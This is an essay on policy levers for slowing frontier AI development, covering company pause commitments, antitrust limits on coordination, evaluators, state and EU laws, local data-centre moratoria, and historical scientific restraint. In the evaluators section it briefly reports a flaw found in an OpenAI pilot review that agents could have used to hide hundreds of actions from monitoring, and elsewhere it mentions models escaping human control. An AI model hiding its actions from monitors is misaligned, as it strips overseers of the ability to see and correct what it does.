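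Anthropic had revised its commitments before. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth of its safety levels, including warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without detailed warning signs for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment, and that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level. This was a much smaller change than dropping the promise to pause, and some revision is reasonable as researchers learn more. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company is free to rewrite when it is due.

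Companies also interpret their own rules. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the METR report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stands. OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, but it decides what is unacceptable.

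But Anthropic announced its six-week delay nine months after withdrawing the promise to pause. Its managers were evidently still willing to slow down when they thought it worthwhile. That willingness is useful, but it could disappear after a change of leadership or a bad quarter.

### Pausing together

Coordination would let companies slow down without falling behind one another. Under a scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work too. They all resume after researchers have studied the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise this: public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single shared auditor, and a legal requirement.

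A direct agreement between companies carries the most antitrust risk. The Sherman Act forbids American companies from agreeing to restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court held that this could not justify suppressing competition. AI companies that agreed to stop training because competition had become dangerous would be making a similar argument. A shared auditor would help them keep their trade secrets but would not remove the antitrust risk of agreeing to pause.

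However, a company may decide on its own to slow down after seeing a rival do so. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Such restraint needs no agreement, but it is fragile because any company can end it with a single release. Google and Anthropic both released new models that autumn, which suggests that the restraint might not have lasted long.

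Common safety standards would be easier to defend in court than a common stopping date. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could define the tests a model must pass before training continues, and each company would stop only when its own model failed. It would not cover developers that chose not to join. Altman told his staff in September that some companies might refuse to slow down, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). He also wrote that by pacing he meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, not stopping, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports.

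### What employees can do

Employees can slow a project most directly by finding something wrong with it. Researchers' concerns during internal testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This works when managers want to hear about problems, and when the problem would also bother customers.

If managers don't want to listen, employees have to act in large numbers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Frontier companies cannot ignore a threat from nearly everyone, but OpenAI's staff were trying to restore a chief executive, and a walkout to stop a training run would put their own shares at risk. The 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for help and did not threaten to strike.

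Even a successful employee protest can shift work to other companies instead of stopping it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

Resigning in public gets attention but removes a worried person from the company. Exame reports that Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic had more than 150 million views within days. Two former researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind then spoke out too. The resignations alarmed members of Congress, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it stopped a training run because of them.

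Job applicants also have some influence. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits if people believe this, and thezvi points out that applicants may praise safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method is also better suited to spreading a testing practice than to stopping research.

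Employees may lose much of this influence if AI takes over more of their work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Until it can, a company whose best researchers leave will slow down.

### What outside evaluators can do

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access matters. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. An earlier Anthropic document had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's corresponding figure rose to 1.9 because it included the unreleased models. Outsiders who studied only public models would have underestimated how fast the company was moving. METR's work is separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September, and began before them.

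Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the findings harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what caused the acceleration could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on some of the most important points.

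METR takes no payment for its evaluations. But it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, because a company that dislikes a report can withhold that access.

Evaluators can't order repairs either. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the fixes. If an evaluator thinks a training run is dangerous and the managers disagree, the evaluator can only warn the public, as far as confidentiality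 allows.

Evaluators could still make company pauses less fragile by telling each company what the others are doing. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. An organisation with staff inside every frontier company could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic's delay was genuine without revealing Anthropic's plans. The White House accord of September recommends similar outside checks for the other large developers, but they can refuse.

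## What states, cities and researchers can slow

States, cities and groups of scientists can act without waiting for the US or Chinese government, and in 2026 many states and cities did. Their measures are far easier to adopt than a global halt. A large developer can turn away an outside evaluator, but it can't ignore a state law if it wants to do business in that state. Still, some of these measures barely affect research, and others mostly move it elsewhere.

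### State and European laws on frontier AI

California nearly enacted a fairly strong law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them.

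A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature's version would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed. The final law is mainly about transparency. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that a new state office will give developers a way to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on disclosure and audits and sets no limit on training.

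The weaker bills passed because they required little that the companies weren't already doing. Most frontier developers had published safety frameworks, so a law requiring them added little burden and stopped competitors from dropping theirs. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Legislators can also agree that the public should hear about accidents even if they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

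Companies gain little by moving training out of state, because these laws apply to companies that do business there. But the laws do little to slow research. A disclosure law could slow it indirectly if an incident report alarmed customers or led to a lawsuit. Even SB 1047 would have delayed particular models that failed its test, without limiting how fast companies could train the next ones.

The European Union has more power. Its AI Act normally puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Losing the European market would hurt a company far more than a $1 million fine. But the company could still train the model in Texas, use it in its own laboratory and sell it outside the EU. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it kept a new Llama model out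 of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The EU's power would slow research only if a company changed its model for every market or needed the European revenue to pay for the next one.

### How much building local opposition has stopped

Frontier research needs data centres, and local limits on them are popular. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. By late July the Bipartisan Policy Center had counted 54 local moratoria, S&P Global reports.

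State governments have been more hesitant. At least 15 had considered a statewide moratorium by July, but New York was the first to impose one, through an order by Hochul. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. Narrower state bills have passed somewhat more often. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) cites a law firm's count of more than 200 state bills on the industry in 2025, of which 40 became law.

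Moratoria seem easiest to pass where few developers want to build. New York's order stops permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, but the state had only six new data centres of any size in planning in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) points out that the largest developers had mostly gone elsewhere. Boise banned "mega data centers" in November, when it had no applications for one.

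The pauses also tend to be short. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7–5, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Cities are cautious partly because of the legal risk. A permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because a data centre is a legal use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Moratoriums often exempt projects that already have approval.

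Data Center Watch, an initiative of the analysis firm 10a Labs, has the broadest count of affected projects. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* then found at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in only three months. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives a figure of $68 billion for the next quarter.

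These totals include delayed projects as well as blocked ones. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancellations. It found 25 in 2025, up from six the year before, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4 percent of the demand that BloombergNEF forecasts for American data centres in 2035. Cancellations are the better measure of what opposition has stopped, though developers may revive a cancelled project under another name in a nearby county.

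Investment has kept growing anyway. In May 2026, after the record quarter for opposition, the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large American companies to $785 billion for the year. Comparing that with the $198 billion of projects that opponents disrupted in the first half of 2026 would overstate the effect of opposition, because a project's value covers several years of spending and developers might never have built some of the projects anyway.

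### The pause in Texas

A pause in Texas could matter more, because frontier developers do want to build there. Nautilus reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate site in Texas. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the power grid. The same day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended.

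The pause held up queued requests for 474 gigawatts from data centres and other large users, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Much of that was speculative, and delaying projects that would never have been built does not slow AI research. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study.

Meanwhile, the projects that mattered most to the frontier went ahead. Six of the eight buildings at Stargate's Abilene campus were ready by 10 September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, while the grid pause was still in force. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects actually being built have their own power and a customer. One is a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid.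 Some construction permits also got through during the permit pause, but the agency suspended them after critics noticed, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The pause therefore mainly affected projects that were years from training anything. If it slows AI research, it will probably do so in 2027 or later, and only if it lasts. Abbott lost his election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to then stop new data centres until legislators pass stricter rules. Her moratorium would be a much better test than New York's of whether such pauses slow AI research.

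### Why water persuades where catastrophe does not

Residents can usually agree that a data centre will affect them even if they disagree about AI, and a city council can reject one without taking a position on superintelligence. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer proposed a $1.5 billion campus that could have needed 2.5 times the city's peak power demand. According to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*, more than 100 residents of the drought-prone county spoke against it, only a handful spoke in favour, and the city turned it down.

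The incentives that protect AI companies in Congress are partly reversed in towns with data centres. Neighbours bear the noise and the strain on water and power, while most of the benefits go to people elsewhere. The neighbours have a strong reason to turn up and object, and the officials they have to persuade already control zoning and permits.

The law also favours concrete complaints. A court can overturn a local board's refusal of a permit if the board relied on speculation rather than facts on the record, according to Legal 500. A board can document a town's peak electricity demand, but it would struggle to document the chance that a model trained there will escape human control. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have started suing to overturn refusals and have won some cases.

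Fear of AI probably still contributes to opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the land-use fights a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life.

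A developer can address complaints about water or electricity by recycling its cooling water, paying for its own power lines or building its own generators. Legislators in New Mexico are already drafting rules for data centres to follow once a moratorium there ends. People who want fewer frontier models may win a moratorium by raising these complaints, but allies who joined them over water or electricity may be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

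### Where the projects go

Developers can often move a project across a border. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior's moratorium doesn't apply in Hermantown. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to local and state restrictions by choosing adjacent states with weaker protections, and recommends a federal moratorium for that reason.

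Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't have to happen near the model's users. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) recommends building new capacity where energy is plentiful and sending AI work there. Other countries are eager to host this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises governments that want AI infrastructure to clear permitting backlogs and create fast-track reviews.

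A simple calculation shows how much leakage matters. Suppose local bans removed a share *f* of the computing power that frontier companies would otherwise have, and that this power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of a joint pause. The companies would reach any given total late by

delay in months = 6 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

If bans removed 15 percent of capacity and none of it moved, the delay would be about six weeks. If companies built four fifths of the lost capacity elsewhere, the shortfall would be 3 percent and the delay eight days. These shares are invented. Because a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, the delay would start closer to six weeks and shrink as the replacements opened. It could be smaller throughout if companies cut other uses of their chips to protect their training runs.

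Nobody has good figures for the share of cancelled data centre projects that move elsewhere. The Insider reports that an independent review for Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different approaches to regulating data centres achieve. Researchers could start with the 25 cancelled projects identified by Heatmap Pro and find out whether the same developer or customer obtained similar capacity elsewhere, and how much later.

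If projects move abroad, a later halt could also become harder. Inspectors could check chips in a few American states more easily than the same chips spread over a dozen countries, some of which might refuse inspections. Campaigners who hope for an international agreement therefore have a reason to prefer a ban that delays a project over one that sends it overseas.

### When scientists have held back

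Scientists can also agree to pause their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Scientists apparently respected the moratorium until February 1975, when the Asilomar conference replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued its own guidelines in 1976 and required its grantees to follow them.

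In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. Early the next year the city allowed the experiments to resume under local rules, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiments to Porton Down, a British military site with the strict containment that American guidelines required for human DNA. Genentech, then a small company, avoided that requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and it made human insulin first.

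The norm against making babies from edited embryos has mostly held for longer. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui did so anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018, and China later imprisoned him. Few have followed him, and a shortage of laboratories can't explain why, because many clinics handle embryos. The medical reward is fairly small, since most couples can avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing their embryos. Investors may see a larger reward. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

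The newest case is mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. They asked researchers not to create any and funders not to pay for attempts. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The technology was probably at least a decade away, so no company had to give up its main product. It is too early to know whether researchers will still hold back once someone is close to succeeding.

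| Work | Few laboratories can do it | Small reward for going ahead | Others can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Yes | Yes, at first | Mostly, through grants and papers |
| Babies from edited embryos | No | Fairly small | Often only afterwards |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes, so far | Mostly, through grants and papers |
| Frontier AI training | Yes | No | Partly, because the sites are so large |
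| Research on AI algorithms | No | No | Hardly |

Frontier training resembles the successful cases of restraint in that few organisations can do it and it is somewhat visible. It differs most in its reward, which is probably the most important condition, since restraint on recombinant DNA research weakened as soon as there was enough to gain from being first to make insulin. Research on algorithms meets none of the three conditions.

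A single violation may also matter more in AI research than in human embryo editing. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and did not make the next such experiment much easier to justify. If one laboratory built an uncontrollable superintelligence, punishing the laboratory afterwards would be no use. The same is true of mirror bacteria, which is why the 38 scientists wanted to stop so early.

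At their own Asilomar conference in 2017, AI researchers agreed on a list of principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Signers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. But the principles didn't specify any experiments to stop, and no funder made following them a condition of funding. Berg's letter was more effective because scientists could tell exactly which experiments it covered.

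### What funders, publishers and individuals can withhold

Grace lists less dramatic ways to slow AI. Funders can move money from larger models to theory and safety, companies can publish less of what would help their competitors, and researchers can choose other work. She also suggests a journal that would verify a result and record who found it first, but publish the details later. This would remove scientists' usual reason to rush to publish.

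Physicists tried withholding results before the atomic bomb was built. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and the effort collapsed. Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy was only one of several reasons the German project failed, but the case shows that withholding a paper can delay a rival by years.

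In AI, secrecy would slow followers more than leaders. Frontier companies already hide many of their best methods for commercial reasons, so a new journal policy would change little for them. It could have more effect on developers who learn from published work, including those in China. The delay may be short when the method is already public. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University released a similar model that August, about three months before OpenAI released its own.

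Public and charitable funders have less control over AI than the National Institutes of Health had over recombinant DNA. They could probably slow work on larger models at universities by cutting off funding, but companies pay for frontier training with money from customers and shareholders. If a university or pension fund sold its shares in an AI company, another investor would buy them, so the sale would affect the company only if so many shareholders sold that it found it harder to raise money.

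An individual can almost always refuse to do capabilities research, but the effect on the frontier is usually tiny. If a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and replaces one who leaves with someone 90 percent as good, it loses 0.01 percent of its research, or less than an hour's progress a year. Losing a researcher with a rare skill could have a far larger effect. Someone who moves to safety work also does something useful, whether or not the frontier slows.

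Grace discusses an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that pressure of this kind mostly affects careful people. If only researchers who fear a catastrophe stay away from frontier companies, those companies will have fewer employees who notice or object to a dangerous model. This is a good argument against a general boycott by safety-minded people, but a weaker one against state and European laws, which bind every company that sells in those places, whether careful or careless.

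### Whether small measures add up

Grace is right that a small delay is still worth something, but delays don't add up when they overlap. If a project has to wait 12 months for a transformer, a 90-day moratorium during those months doesn't delay it any further. This overlap may be common. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a forecast that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Some projects whose delays are attributed to local opposition would have been late anyway.

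Combining measures works best when they restrict different things that a company can't easily replace. Similar limits on power in Texas and a neighboring state reinforce each other, because a company can't avoid one by building in the other state. Texas, New Mexico and other attractive states acting together would slow building far more than 50 scattered towns would. A law requiring incident reports would add almost no delay, though it could give legislators a reason to pass something stronger.

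New Mexico offers some evidence that small efforts can build political will. When four legislators proposed a statewide data center moratorium in July 2026, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By September, Deb Haaland had made a moratorium part of her platform in the governor's race. She won, and has promised to order one on her first day in office. A moratorium could slow major AI construction, because the state is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI.

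One of the four, Micaela Lara Cadena, now suspects that some of her new allies, who helped bring Project Jupiter to the state, are backing a moratorium to dilute the rules that come after it. Another sponsor, Angelica Rubio, shares the concern but hopes they are sincere. The 60-day session that begins in January will show whether the pause leads to lasting limits or mainly to terms for resuming construction.

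California's legislature kept working on AI after the veto of SB 1047, and SB 53 became law within a year. But no state has since enacted SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York dropped a similar ban. Disclosure laws like SB 53 could still lead to stronger laws if they reveal serious incidents. Campaigners who are offered a disclosure law should probably accept it, as long as they don't have to promise to stop asking for more.
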